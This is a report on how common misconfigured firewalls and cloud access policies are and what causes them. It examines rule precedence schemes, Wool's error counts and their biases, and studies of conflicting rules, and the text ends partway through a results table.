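# Misconfigured firewalls and cloud access policies: how common the errors are and what causes them

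## How access rules decide, and what counts as an error

A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between computer networks, or between a network and a single machine. A cloud access policy sets which people and programs may do what to the files, databases and other resources that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). In both cases, an administrator writes rules for what to allow and refuse, and the system applies them as written to every packet of traffic or every request, even when they differ from what the administrator intended. Such a mismatch may expose a private file to the internet or stop staff from reaching something they need. Engineers call this a misconfiguration, though they do not all define the word the same way.

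Researchers have counted misconfigured firewalls since 2004, and there are several competing explanations for the errors. Rule sets may grow too large for anyone to manage. People may misjudge which of two rules takes precedence, misread what a permission covers, knowingly grant too much access, or never change a loose default. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the rules work and what each study counts as an error.

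### What a rule contains

The simplest firewalls, called packet filters, look only at the addressing information on a packet, the unit in which data crosses a network. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a packet filter can check a packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol (commonly TCP or UDP), its port numbers, the interface it passes through, and its direction of travel. A destination port usually identifies a service on the receiving machine; web servers, for instance, listen on TCP port 80. A firewall rule gives values for some of these fields and an action, accept or deny. On routers and many firewalls, the rules form an ordered list called the access control list (ACL).

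A simple policy can require several rules. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that wants to block ChatGPT in its exam areas during finals. Someone has to look up the address ranges of the exam rooms and OpenAI's addresses, pick the two web ports, set the dates and choose "deny". Each combination of source, destination and application then becomes a separate rule.

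*FIREMAN*, a paper by Yuan, Mai and colleagues, describes a tool that checks firewall rules for mistakes. The paper includes the rule `accept tcp 192.168.0.0/16 any`, followed directly by `deny tcp 192.168.1.0/24 any 3127`.

Each line gives an action, a protocol, a source, a destination and, in the second line, a destination port. The number after the slash is how many leading binary digits an address must share with the one shown. So 192.168.0.0/16 covers the 65,536 addresses that begin with 192.168, and 192.168.1.0/24 covers the 256 that begin with 192.168.1. The accept rule lets every machine on the local network open TCP connections to anywhere. The deny rule is meant to stop some of those machines from reaching port 3127, a known backdoor of the MyDoom.A worm. The accept rule also covers all 256 addresses in the deny rule.

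A cloud policy refers to identities and operations instead of addresses and ports. AWS stores most policies as JSON, a structured text format, and divides them into statements. A statement has an effect (allow or deny), one or more actions, usually the resources they apply to, and sometimes a condition. If the policy is attached to a resource, the statement also names a principal, which is the account, user or role it applies to. Statements in a policy attached to a user omit the principal because it is always that user. One statement in the AWS documentation lets a user list and read everything in a bucket (a named container for files) of confidential data, but only after signing in with a second factor. Its actions are `s3:List*` and `s3:Get*`. The asterisk is a wildcard, so each entry covers every operation whose name starts that way, including any that the policy's writer doesn't know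 about.

AWS has nine types of policy, and several can apply to one request. Some only limit what other policies can grant. One type is also called an ACL. In Amazon S3, the storage service, an ACL is an unordered list of grants on a bucket or file, and it has little in common with the ordered list of rules on a router.

### Which rule wins

Rules often overlap. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules as having a conflicting overlap if they perform different actions on a packet that both match. Precedence then determines which action applies.

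Three schemes for deciding access are relevant here. The rules in a list are numbered from 1 to n, and K is the set of numbers of the rules that match a given packet.

- First match applies the action of the lowest number in K.
- Last match applies the action of the highest number in K.
- Deny-overrides refuses the packet if any rule in K is a deny, and otherwise accepts it if K contains an accept.

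If K is empty, no rule matches the packet, so the system applies its default. Under default deny, it refuses the packet.

Router ACLs normally use first match, which means the device reads from the top, applies the first rule that fits and stops. The packet filter of the OpenBSD operating system uses last match. According to OpenBSD's *pf.conf* manual, the filter checks the rules in order and applies the last one that matches, unless an earlier matching rule is marked `quick`, which ends the search there. AWS permission policies use deny-overrides. One applicable deny in any policy blocks the request (AWS, 2025), and the order in which AWS evaluates the policies doesn't matter, according to its *Evaluation logic*. The firewall built into Windows works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules*, an explicit block rule overrides any conflicting allow rule, and administrators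 cannot set their own rule order.

Now take one packet, sent over TCP from 192.168.1.5 to port 3127 on some outside machine. Both of the rules above match it. Under first match the accept rule comes up first, the packet leaves the network, and the firewall never reaches the deny rule. Under last match the deny rule is the later of the two, so the packet stops. Under deny-overrides it stops as well, because a matching deny exists. Swapping the two lines changes the first two results and leaves the last alone:

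| Precedence | Accept rule above deny rule | Deny rule above accept rule |
|---|---|---|
| First match | packet gets out | packet stops |
| Last match | packet stops | packet gets out |
| Deny-overrides | packet stops | packet stops |

Yuan and colleagues remark that the deny rule "is correct by itself", and so it is. The fault lies entirely in where it stands.

The default applies when a packet matches no rule. If 192.168.1.5 sends a UDP packet, neither rule matches, because both cover only TCP. A Cisco router drops the packet, because every ACL ends with an unwritten rule that denies whatever is left. OpenBSD's filter passes unmatched packets, and its manual suggests `block all` as the first rule for anyone who wants to deny them instead. An administrator who copied the two lines from a Cisco router to an OpenBSD machine would therefore block the worm's port but let out all UDP traffic.

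In a cloud policy, a later rule allowing an operation can override a refusal by default but not a refusal by rule. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the example of a policy that allows account-management operations beginning with `Get` or `List` and denies those ending in `Report`. `GetOrganizationsAccessReport` matches both statements, and the deny overrides the allow. `CreatePolicy` matches neither, so AWS refuses it by default, which it calls an implicit deny. If a colleague later attaches a second policy that allows both operations, AWS will permit `CreatePolicy` but still refuse `GetOrganizationsAccessReport`.

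Many administrators work under more than one of these schemes, sometimes within a single account. AWS, for example, uses deny-overrides for permission policies but first match for network ACLs, which filter traffic at the edge of a subnet. According to AWS's *Network ACL rules*, the lowest-numbered matching rule applies even if a higher-numbered one contradicts it. In *Custom network ACL*, AWS therefore advises placing a deny rule before a rule that allows a wide range of ports. Oracle's documentation for the last-match filter recommends the reverse order, with general rules above detailed ones. Its example blocks all inbound traffic in the first line and then opens ports 22 and 25. On a first-match device, the same three lines would block all inbound traffic. XACML, a standard language for access policies, lets policy writers choose the rule-combining algorithm that resolves contradictions,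 as Shen (2023) describes in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*.

The scheme also determines which kind of error a misjudgement causes. Under first match, a narrow deny placed below a broad accept fails to block the traffic it was written for. Under deny-overrides, an administrator who wrongly expects an allow to override a deny ends up with a blocked request, which is why Microsoft warns administrators to check for block rules that inadvertently overlap with traffic they want to permit. If data is exposed in a deny-overrides system, the more likely explanation is therefore an allow that covers too much or a deny that nobody wrote. Within a single AWS account, a bucket policy that names a user directly can also grant access even though the user's own policies contain no allow. An administrator who relied on the missing allow to keep that user out has made a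 mistake, but no allow has overridden a deny.

### Three tests of error

Whether a setting is wrong depends on what it is compared with. Studies have used three comparisons, and the choice affects both how many errors they count and what can be concluded from that number.

A guideline test compares a rule set with published recommendations and can be done without talking to the owner. One of Scarfone and Hoffman's many recommendations is that a firewall at the edge of a network should block incoming packets whose source address is in a range reserved for private networks, such as 192.168.0.0/16. The test takes little effort and is repeatable, so it suits counting errors across many rule sets. But the people who write guidelines have not seen the network, and they do not always agree. Scarfone and Hoffman advise blocking all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy does not expressly permit,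 while Microsoft recommends allowing outbound traffic by default in most deployments because that makes applications easier to install. A Windows machine that follows Microsoft's advice therefore fails a test based on Scarfone and Hoffman's.

A conflict test compares the rules with each other and, in its basic form, needs only the configuration. Yuan and colleagues treat a rule as an error if earlier rules cancel it completely, as happens to the deny rule in the example. They issue only a warning for most partial overlaps, because administrators often write exceptions that way on purpose. They point out that nobody can be certain whether such an overlap is a misconfiguration without knowing what the administrator intended.

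Searching for overlapping rules with opposite actions also turns up false conflicts. Ding and colleagues describe two sources of these false alarms: an earlier rule may already have decided the traffic, or the traffic may never pass through the device that holds the conflicting rule. When they left out the checks for these cases, detection accuracy fell by about 70 percent. The checks require the order of the rules and a map of the network's routes. Operators decide how to resolve the genuine conflicts that the system finds, because the right answer can depend on business considerations missing from the configuration. Mondal and colleagues ran into the same limit when they used a language model to write new rules. The model could produce a correct rule but could not infer where it belonged in the existing list, so their tool shows the operator an example that two placements would treat differently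 and has the operator choose the correct result.

The conflict test also has a blind spot. A firewall with the single rule "accept any" contains no conflict at all.

An intention test compares the setting with what its owner wanted. The clearest early model comes from internet routing, where networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. For *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration*, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson watched these announcements from 23 vantage points for three weeks, then asked the operators behind each suspicious incident whether it was a misconfiguration and how it happened. Their slides for the talk *understanding bgp misconfiguration* (2002) note that routing has no universally accepted list of dos and don'ts, and define misconfiguration as behaviour that the operator did not intend. The data for such a test are hard to get, because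 a researcher needs both the setting and a person responsible for it who remembers what was intended and answers honestly.

Because owners are so hard to reach, researchers often use a substitute for the owners' intentions. Shen sorts the substitutes into formal specifications, test cases, and patterns that an algorithm extracts from past settings or access records on the assumption that most of them are right. In *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, Bauer, Garriss and Reiter used patterns from past accesses to predict which permissions people would soon need, and left it to the appropriate administrator to consent to each change. That consent is decent evidence that the old setting was wrong, but it doesn't show how the error came about, and Shen observes that the administrator still has to investigate the system to find out. The study also dealt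 only with access that the system wrongly refused.

Excess access is harder to catch than blocked access. Shen notes that a system that grants too much access behaves normally, and no one complains. Capital One, an American bank, took four months after the original misconfiguration to discover a breach that affected more than 100 million people. Ding and colleagues spoke to a university network operator who deploys new rules and fixes conflicts when users report them. That procedure will find rules that block too much but will seldom find rules that allow too much. A survey that relies on errors the owners already know about is likely to have the same bias.

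### Five causes behind the same two lines

Of the three tests, only the intention test can reveal a cause, because the causes differ in what somebody knew and wanted when the rule went in, and the text of the rule does not record that. Suppose an auditor finds the two-line example on a first-match firewall, with port 3127 open. Any of these histories could lie behind it:

- Precedence error: the author misjudges which of several matching rules wins. Here the administrator believes that a narrow deny beats a broad accept wherever it stands.
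- Scope error: the author misjudges what a single rule, group name or wildcard covers. The administrator takes 192.168.0.0/16 to mean only the addresses that begin with 192.168.0 and sees no overlap.
- Deliberate over-grant: the author knows that the permission is broader than needed and accepts that. The administrator notices that the port is still open and leaves it, since a tighter accept rule would mean listing every service the staff use.
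- Slip: the author knows the right rule but types, selects or places the wrong one. The administrator means to paste the deny at the top and pastes it at the bottom.
- Inherited setting: nobody chose the permission, which came from a default, a template or an older version. The broad accept was in the template for new routers, and a script later added the worm rule at the end of every list.

The guideline test and the conflict test would each give the same result for all five cases. Measuring over-privilege (the gap between the permissions granted and those used or needed) would not distinguish the cases either, because any of the five can produce a gap of the same size.

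Cloud defaults create the same ambiguity. A new subnet on AWS may use the default network ACL, which allows all traffic in and out, according to AWS's *Default network ACL*. A private connection point to an AWS service gets a full-access policy unless the customer attaches another. Either default is an inherited setting if the administrator never looked at it, but a deliberate over-grant if the administrator read the documentation, judged the risk small and left it in place. In Amazon S3, an administrator can make a scope error by misreading the name of a permission group that covers far more people than they suppose.

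The intention test also handles deliberate over-grants poorly. An administrator who knowingly left a port open may well say they wanted it open, and by that test the setting is not an error, even if it violates a guideline. A better questionnaire would ask whether the person knew how far the permission reached and whether a narrower one would have been enough. It would also have to allow for embarrassment, since it may be easier to admit pasting something in the wrong place than to admit knowing about a problem and leaving it.

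Two of the five causes, slips and inherited settings, involve neither misunderstanding the rules nor intending the wrong result. Someone who makes a slip understood the rules and intended the right result, and an inherited setting may reflect no intention at all. Misunderstandings also differ in the repairs they need. A firewall whose decisions don't depend on rule order rules out the precedence error that opened port 3127, but it doesn't help a person who writes an accept rule for 65,536 addresses while thinking of 256. That person needs to see what the rule covers. Neither repair will do much to change the behavior of an administrator who already knows that the rule is loose and finds a tight one too much work, and a default that no one looks at changes only when the vendor changes it.

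Mahajan and colleagues made a finer distinction between slips, which they call inadvertent errors, and mistakes, where the plan itself was wrong. Their "mistakes" category would still combine precedence errors with scope errors. A survey with only two answers would be less precise, because respondents would probably count slips and unchanged defaults as "misunderstanding", making that share too high. The shares also don't have to add up to 100 percent, because an error can have more than one cause. For example, a template can supply the broad accept rule, and an administrator can then misjudge where the deny rule has to go.

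## The view that rule sets outgrow their managers

One explanation for firewall errors is that rule sets grow until nobody can keep track of them. Its main proponent is Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who published counts of errors in working corporate firewalls in 2004 and 2010. Wool (2006) told the Firewall Wizards mailing list that the root causes are human, because people "just can't wrap [their] heads around the complexity of big firewall configs". He thought the choice of vendor mattered only marginally, since the same types of people in the same organisations would run any product. He used the phrase "small is beautiful" in both the 2004 and 2010 articles to advise keeping configurations small.

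### The 2004 count

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets from Check Point's FireWall-1. They dated from 2000 and 2001 and came mostly from companies in industries such as telecommunications, finance, energy and healthcare. The rule sets ranged from 5 to 2,671 rules, with an average of 144.

Wool did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do, or even which machines were web servers and which were desktops. He therefore took the position of an outside auditor and applied a guideline test with 12 items:

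| Item | Error if | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no "stealth rule" drops traffic addressed to the firewall itself | missing rule |
| 2–4 | a checkbox lets DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP, or ICMP pass from anywhere to anywhere (one error each) | breadth |
| 5 | the firewall accepts logins over insecure protocols such as Telnet | risky service |
| 6 | more than five machines can manage the firewall | breadth |
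| 7 | machines outside the network can manage the firewall | breadth |
| 8 | NetBIOS (Windows file and printer sharing) can cross in any direction | risky service |
| 9 | traffic can reach the portmapper, a Unix service with a long history of insecurity | risky service |
| 10 | a named group of addresses includes machines on more than one side of the firewall | breadth |
| 11 | a rule lets "Any" service into the network | breadth |
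| 12 | an outbound rule allows "Any" destination | breadth |

DNS is the internet's system for looking up names, and ICMP carries diagnostic messages such as pings. The third column is not from Wool, but it is relevant to the later discussion of what the count can show.

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half the firewalls, and only one firewall had a single error. Wool conceded that the two most common errors, items 10 and 12, were open to dispute. But almost 80 percent of the firewalls let "Any" service in and accepted insecure logins, and he called these errors "gross mistakes by any account".

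To test whether larger rule sets had more errors, he needed a measure of size. The number of rules was not enough, because one Check Point rule can name many sources, destinations and services, and it applies to traffic between every pair of the firewall's network connections, or interfaces. His measure, rule-set complexity (RC), adds the named address definitions, called objects, and the number of possible pairs of interfaces:

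RC = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

RC ranged from 30 to 8,521. All the firewalls with three errors or fewer had an RC below 100, and none of the complex ones was well configured. A small rule set was no guarantee, though: two with an RC below 100 had six or more errors. The line that best fitted the data was

errors ≈ ln(RC) + 1.5

This gives about 6 errors at an RC of 100 and about 8 at 1,000. Wool called the prediction "crude but fairly accurate", but it is more crude than accurate. At an RC of 1,000, the lines he drew one standard deviation either side of the fit are at about 5 errors and just over 12, and the most errors a firewall could have was 12.

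The study also compared software versions, because Check Point had changed several defaults in version 4.1. The company switched off the three checkboxes in items 2 to 4 and added a setup wizard that wrote a stealth rule and a rule to drop NetBIOS. These changes could have removed five errors, but the average fell by only about 2.5, from 9.63 errors in versions 3.0 and 4.0 to 7.17 in version 4.1 and its successor, NG, although the older group contained only eight firewalls. Wool explains that the improvements helped only people who installed a new firewall or wrote a policy from scratch, because upgraded rule sets kept their old, insecure settings.

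### The 2010 count

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise on 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls. Eight of the original 12 items applied only to Check Point, so he drew up a new list of 36 that would work for either vendor. Of these, 21 cover traffic entering the network, nine cover traffic leaving it, five cover traffic between internal segments, and one covers any rule that allows every service to every destination.

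Some of the items use a threshold. A company with a website has to let web traffic in, so inbound web traffic is not an error in itself. It becomes one if it can reach more than 256 addresses, because few networks have hundreds of web servers. The main results were:

- More than 80 percent of the firewalls let over 256 machines send email directly to the outside.
- More than 60 percent allowed outbound peer-to-peer file sharing.
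- More than 60 percent had a rule allowing any service to any destination.
- More than 45 percent let DNS, file transfer or email traffic in to over 256 addresses.
- 42 percent let NetBIOS in from outside.

Wool also replaced RC, which did not suit Cisco's products and, he felt, gave too little weight to interfaces. A PIX has a separate list of rules for each interface, whereas a Check Point firewall has one list for all of them. The new measure, firewall complexity (FC), imitates a conversion from one to the other by copying the Check Point list onto every interface:

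- Check Point: FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects
- Cisco PIX: FC = lines in the configuration file − 50

The 50 lines are an allowance for boilerplate. Across both vendors, the fitted line was

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

The Check Point rule sets had medians of 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with those values has an FC of (79 × 4) + 572 = 888. The logarithm of 888 is about 2.95, so the formula gives 8 × 2.95 − 10 = 13.6, or about 14 of the 36 possible errors. The one-standard-deviation lines at that size are at about 8 and 21 errors. Under the 2004 formula, the same firewall has an RC of 657 and about 8 of the 12 errors on the older list.

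Each tenfold increase in firewall complexity (FC) adds eight errors, and a firewall with an FC of 10,000 has 22. In an eWeek article for practitioners, Wool reported that 75 percent of the most complex firewalls had at least 20 errors. He concluded that administrators cannot manage complex rule sets effectively.

This time the software version made no difference for either vendor. Wool believes the earlier improvement appeared because eight of the 12 original items depended on global options in Check Point's interface, and the defaults for those options had become safer. All 36 new items depend on rules that administrators write themselves, and neither vendor had changed how those rules work.

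The vendor did seem to matter. In the longer technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), the median PIX firewall had 6 errors and the median Check Point firewall had 14. Part of that gap reflects size, since the median FC was 315 for PIX and 1,117 for Check Point. But at comparable complexity the PIX firewalls still had about five fewer errors, as large a gap as the formula would predict from a fourfold difference in size. Wool suggests that the PIX language is so hard to learn that administrators write smaller configurations. That could explain why the files are short, but it is less clear why they have fewer errors than Check Point files of the same FC. The gap may be partly due to how FC is measured, which is by counting lines for PIX but rules, interfaces and objects for Check Point. The five PIX firewalls with an FC of 1,000 or more were about as bad as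 the worst Check Point ones, though five is too small a sample to be conclusive.

### Who was in the samples

The percentages describe a small, self-selected group. Wool put the number of firewalls in operation at hundreds of thousands, and he warned in both studies that his samples might be biased towards badly configured ones. The organisations in the 2004 study had paid for an audit, and those in the 2010 study had bought software to do one. According to the technical report, some buyers felt that their rule sets had become too complex to manage without better tools.

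This bias probably distorts the percentages more than the link with size. If organisations seek an audit either because their firewall is large or because it is causing problems, the small firewalls in the sample will tend to be those with problems. That would make small rule sets look worse than they usually are and so weaken the correlation.

Wool also had a commercial interest in the result. He co-founded AlgoSec, the company that sells the audit tool, and was its chief technical officer. *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies* (2011), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed this out, and Wool replied in the comments that it was no secret and that he had used the company's products for his studies. The belief that people cannot manage large rule sets unaided helps sell the tool, although his main recommendation, to use smaller firewalls, does not require buying it. Non-disclosure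 agreements covered the 2010 rule sets, so outsiders could not simply repeat the count.

In his defence, Wool cited the experience of colleagues and the spread of worms such as Blaster, which a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked. These are reasons to believe that many firewalls were too loose, but they have no bearing on whether the size of their rule sets was the cause.

### A standard that moves

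Guidelines disagree with one another and change over time. In *What Do Firewalls Protect?*, Peisert, Bishop and Marzullo (2010) object that best practices are "rapidly moving targets". They cite ipfw, a firewall included with Apple's operating system. A careful community effort to recommend rules for ipfw produced a large and complicated rule set, but Apple's own default was a different firewall with a simpler interface and coarser control. It is hard to tell which of the two an auditor should take as best practice.

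Wool's second study has the same problem. Wool judged rule sets from 2003 to 2005 partly by a payment-card security standard from 2006 and a list of top security risks from 2007. Several of the study's items, including the ones on instant messaging and peer-to-peer services, cite the 2007 list. An administrator who allowed instant messaging in 2003 may not have broken any rule that existed at the time.

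The thresholds are also debatable. The most common error in the study was letting more than 256 machines send email directly, but Wool concedes in a footnote that this may be appropriate for a small company without its own mail server. He also concedes that item 12 in the 2004 list, an outbound rule to "Any" destination, can be safe if other rules restrict it.

Wool's list also gives every error equal weight, which he chose to avoid deciding how many medium risks add up to a high one. Inbound Telnet counts as one error, and so do inbound Microsoft services. Instead of using guidelines, Peisert and his co-authors compared 794 rule sets, from organisations with a median of about 30 users, with lists of known vulnerabilities and frequently attacked ports. By their count, 88 percent of the rule sets blocked Telnet, for which the vulnerability database held about 65 entries. Only 2 percent blocked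 port 445, used for Windows file sharing, which had at least 896 entries. Some firewalls may have refused port 445 by default without a rule that named it.

Because the two lists differ, their totals cannot show whether firewalls improved between the studies, but one item allows a rough comparison. In the 2004 study, almost 80 percent of the firewalls allowed inbound "Any" service. In the 2010 study, at most 42 percent did, since the chart of results ranks errors from most to least common and places this one below NetBIOS. The addition of Cisco firewalls may account for some of the drop, but it is still weak evidence that the error had become less common.

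### Whether size is the cause

A large rule set would contain more errors than a small one even if administrators managed both with equal care. Suppose each rule has a 1 percent chance of failing a particular check, whatever the size of the set. The chance that at least one of n rules fails is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 10 rules, 55 percent for 79 rules, and 99.8 percent for 617 rules, the size of the largest Check Point set in the 2010 study.

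The rate of errors per rule would help to separate the two explanations. It should rise with the size of the rule set if complexity overwhelms people, and stay flat if larger sets merely offer more chances to fail. Wool's data do not give this rate, because he recorded only whether each type of error was present, not how many rules caused it. He reasoned that an attacker who can get in through one rule does not need ten. That is sensible for measuring risk, but not for testing his explanation. The chance explanation does not explain every error either. The checkboxes in the 2004 list have nothing to do with the number of rules, and a larger rule set has more chances to include a stealth rule, so its absence should become less common.

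The formula also gives limited support to Wool's advice to put each new subnet behind its own firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. Splitting the firewall with an FC of 888 into two of 444 would leave about 11 errors on each, or 22 in all, compared with 14 before. There may still be good reasons to split it, though they come from network design and not from the regression. Many of the 22 would be the same errors appearing twice, and an attacker who got through one firewall might reach only part of the network.

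Age is another possible cause. In the 2004 study, firewalls on Sun hardware tended to be worse configured than those on Nokia or Windows systems. Wool had expected them to be the best configured, since owners of such expensive hardware could presumably also afford better administrators. He suspected that Sun systems had longer histories and several administrators, and were generally more complex, any of which could produce the errors. Besides having had time to grow, an old rule set may contain exceptions for projects that ended long ago and defaults from before version 4.1, and its original author may have left.

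Devil's Advocate Security's *An Analysis of Firewall Rulebase (Mis)Management Practices* (2009) summarises a survey by Chapple, D'Arcy and Striegel with 101 valid responses. The survey found that the average rule set had doubled in size since 2000 and that administrators changed their rules often. Chapple, D'Arcy and Striegel recommended adequate staffing and skills as well as automatic error detection. BizTech (2011), a trade magazine, advised reviewing every rule at least once a quarter. If the real problem is understaffing or a lack of reviews, a small neglected rule set could have more errors than a large one with enough people to maintain it.

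Separating these causes would require knowing the age of each rule set, how many people had edited it and how often they reviewed it. Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues (2015) did something similar for network failures in *Management Plane Analytics*. They studied more than 850 networks belonging to a large online service provider and developed a method for inferring which management practices affect a network's health. The 51 network operators they surveyed held widely differing opinions, so expert judgement is a poor substitute for such data. Their work concerns network health rather than excess access, but the approach would also suit firewall errors.

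### What kind of error the lists contain

If rule sets become too complex for administrators to manage, the clearest sign should be errors that depend on several rules at once, such as a deny rule placed below a broader accept rule. Neither of Wool's lists has an item for such errors. Of the 12 items in the 2004 list, eight concern overly broad access, three concern risky services, and one concerns a missing rule. The evidence on errors involving several rules comes from other researchers' counts of conflicting rules.

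Rule order comes up only in minor ways. On a first-match firewall, the restrictions that make an "Any" destination safe have to come above the rule that contains it. According to Wool, the error in the 2010 list for opening more than 2,000 inbound ports usually arises when someone allows all ports and places a few denies above that rule. Those denies are in the right place and work, but there are too few of them to offset such a broad accept.

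Most of the errors are visible in a single line, so an administrator can notice that a rule lets "Any" service into the network without keeping all 600 rules in mind. Item 10 is harder to spot because the administrator has to look up which addresses a name stands for. Wool explains that people usually assume a named group is either internal or external and write the rule accordingly, which makes item 10 a likely scope error. He also notes that leaving out the port number on a PIX opens all ports. Someone who does this may have misunderstood the default or forgotten to type the number.

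Size could still contribute indirectly. In a large rule set, a broad rule may survive as an inherited setting because nobody rereads it, or an administrator may write one as a deliberate over-grant because working out a narrow rule would take hours. Wool's figures are compatible with both of these explanations and with his own, because no item on either of his lists of errors records why anyone wrote a rule.

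### Later audits

Later studies of real rule sets have added cases but have not repeated the regression. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) examines Wool's claim that no good high-complexity rule sets exist, using a university firewall with about 2,983 rules, more than any in his 2004 sample. For SSH, a protocol for remote login, the policy reduced to 24 groups of addresses with equal access rights and 496 permissions between the groups. A long list of rules can therefore express a policy with far fewer distinct parts. The computed policy did not exactly match the firewall's configuration. The evaluation took the existing access rules as the policy and did not assess whether they were good, so it neither confirms nor refutes Wool's claim.

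The clearest warning against relying on small size comes from *Case Studies of SCADA Firewall Configurations and the Implications for Best Practices* (Ranathunga, Roughan and colleagues, 2016). The study examined firewall configurations from seven industrial control networks, of the kind that run power stations and waterworks. The networks were simple and the equipment critical. Most had explicit rules to keep insecure protocols such as Telnet away from the control equipment, but in all seven, other firewall settings let such traffic through. The configurations averaged 764 lines. One described in detail had 432, which gives an FC of 382 and, by Wool's formula, about 11 predicted errors. The results do not contradict Wool's correlation, but they show that even a simple network can have a configuration long enough for errors to be likely.

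The same study shows a weakness in any measure based on counting rules. In one network, the average ACL contained 1,034 rules when written out in full but only 24 when the administrators used named groups of addresses and services. Both versions allow the same traffic. The shorter one is easier to read, but each name can stand for many addresses or services, so a low count does not necessarily mean there is less to understand.

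Ranathunga and colleagues also found some evidence of how errors arose. The 432-line configuration had 14 entries with wrong addresses, some of which had the source and destination swapped, apparently through a slip. All seven configurations had comments beside the rules, the nearest thing to a record of what the rules were meant to do. In one network the comments did not make the rules' purpose clear, and in two others some comments described different traffic from what the rules allowed.

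## The view that people misjudge which rule wins

Researchers have looked for precedence errors, which are missing from Wool's lists, by comparing rules with each other and by watching people write them. One group changed the precedence scheme to see whether people would make fewer mistakes.

There are good reasons to expect precedence errors. To place a new rule correctly on a first-match device, an administrator has to know how it overlaps with the existing rules, which its text doesn't show. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) point out in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* that a large company may have hundreds of rules that different administrators wrote at different times. The errors are also easy to miss, since whoever wrote a deny rule that never takes effect can reread it and find nothing wrong.

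In *First Step Towards Automatic Correction of Firewall Policy Faults*, Chen, Liu and colleagues call wrong rule order a common fault and say it happens when someone adds a new rule at the top of a list without thinking carefully about the rules below. They give no count of their own, and the work they cite for this is the same one they cite for the broader statement that most real firewalls contain faults. Their experiments used 40 real firewalls with faults the researchers generated themselves, so the results show how well a program can repair a misordered list, not how often people produce one.

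### Four ways for two rules to overlap

Both Al-Shaer's group and Yuan and colleagues sort overlapping rules into types. The examples here are from Yuan and colleagues and assume first match.

| Type | Upper rule | Lower rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | `accept udp any 192.168.1.0/24` | `deny udp 172.16.1.0/24 192.168.1.0/24` | the lower rule never applies |
| Generalization | `deny udp 172.16.1.0/24 192.168.1.0/24` | `accept udp 172.16.1.0/24 any` | the upper rule is an exception to the lower one |
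| Correlation | `accept udp any 192.168.1.0/24` | `deny udp 10.1.1.0/24 192.168.0.0/16` | the rules share some traffic, and order decides what happens to it |
| Redundancy | `accept ip 192.168.99.0/24 192.168.99.0/24` | `accept ip 192.168.99.56/32 192.168.99.57/32` | the lower rule changes nothing |

Shadowing, generalization and correlation are all conflicting overlaps. Two redundant rules have the same action, so it doesn't matter which of them wins.

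The open MyDoom port was a case of shadowing, which both groups treat as an error. If the administrator swaps the two rules, the pair becomes a generalization. Both groups issue only a warning for generalizations and correlations.

Several rules can also jointly shadow another. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two denies each cover half of the range 10.1.1.0/24, and an accept for the whole range follows them. Because neither deny covers the whole range, a program that compares rules two at a time, as Al-Shaer's does, would treat each deny as a harmless exception and miss that the accept never applies.

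### Twelve administrators and a set policy

Al-Shaer and colleagues gave 12 network administrators two exercises in which they had to write firewall rules for a given security policy. In one exercise the network had a single firewall, and the answers averaged 40 rules. In the other it had three firewalls, and the answers averaged 90 rules in total. The researchers then ran their analysis program on the answers and compared the number of anomalies with the number of rules:

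| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

For answers of average length, this means about three anomalies for an expert and 11 for a beginner on the single firewall, and about 16 for an expert and 35 for a beginner on the three firewalls.

Beginners did worse than experts, and everyone did worse when they had several devices to think about, which fits the view that precedence is hard. The percentages are less reliable than this pattern, because 12 people took part across three levels of experience, an average of four per level.

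They also cover more than precedence errors. An anomaly can be a redundant rule, a rule for traffic that never passes through the firewall, or a sensible exception. Under these definitions, even a final rule that denies all remaining traffic forms a generalization with every accept rule above it. Al-Shaer and colleagues note a "high percentage" of redundant and spurious rules at every level of experience, but their discussion gives no figure. Redundant rules slow a firewall slightly but do not let the wrong packets through, so part of each total, probably a large part, was harmless.

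Spurious rules can occur only where there is more than one firewall. They arise when a firewall near the source allows packets that another firewall, nearer the destination, blocks. The packets never arrive, because they have to get past every firewall on their path, so a chain of firewalls works much like deny-overrides. They still cross part of the network, which Al-Shaer and colleagues consider a risk because an attacker could flood that part with traffic. Some of the increase from one firewall to three therefore comes from a type of anomaly that a single firewall cannot have.

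The exercises were a rare chance for an intention test, because the researchers had set the policy themselves. They could have checked which packets each administrator's rules handled wrongly, but instead they reported how often the rules interfered with each other. By that measure, an administrator who wrote five correct exceptions scores worse than one who forgot five rules.

Al-Shaer and colleagues also ran the program on real rules from their university and from local companies. It found many anomalies that people had missed when reading the rules, but the researchers do not give a count. Their rule editor warns administrators about a new anomaly between firewalls but lets them go ahead, since they may be creating it on purpose to block some traffic temporarily or test a firewall in live use.

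### Three configurations in use

Yuan and colleagues obtained three real configurations for their 2006 paper. Such files are hard to get because they contain sensitive security information. Two came from Cisco PIX firewalls at businesses and one from an OpenBSD filter on a campus. Their tool, FIREMAN, works out which traffic the rules let through and compares it with a list of traffic that most firewalls should block. It also checks for conflicts and redundancies.

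| Configuration | Rules | Policy violations | Order conflicts | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIX, first business | 249 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
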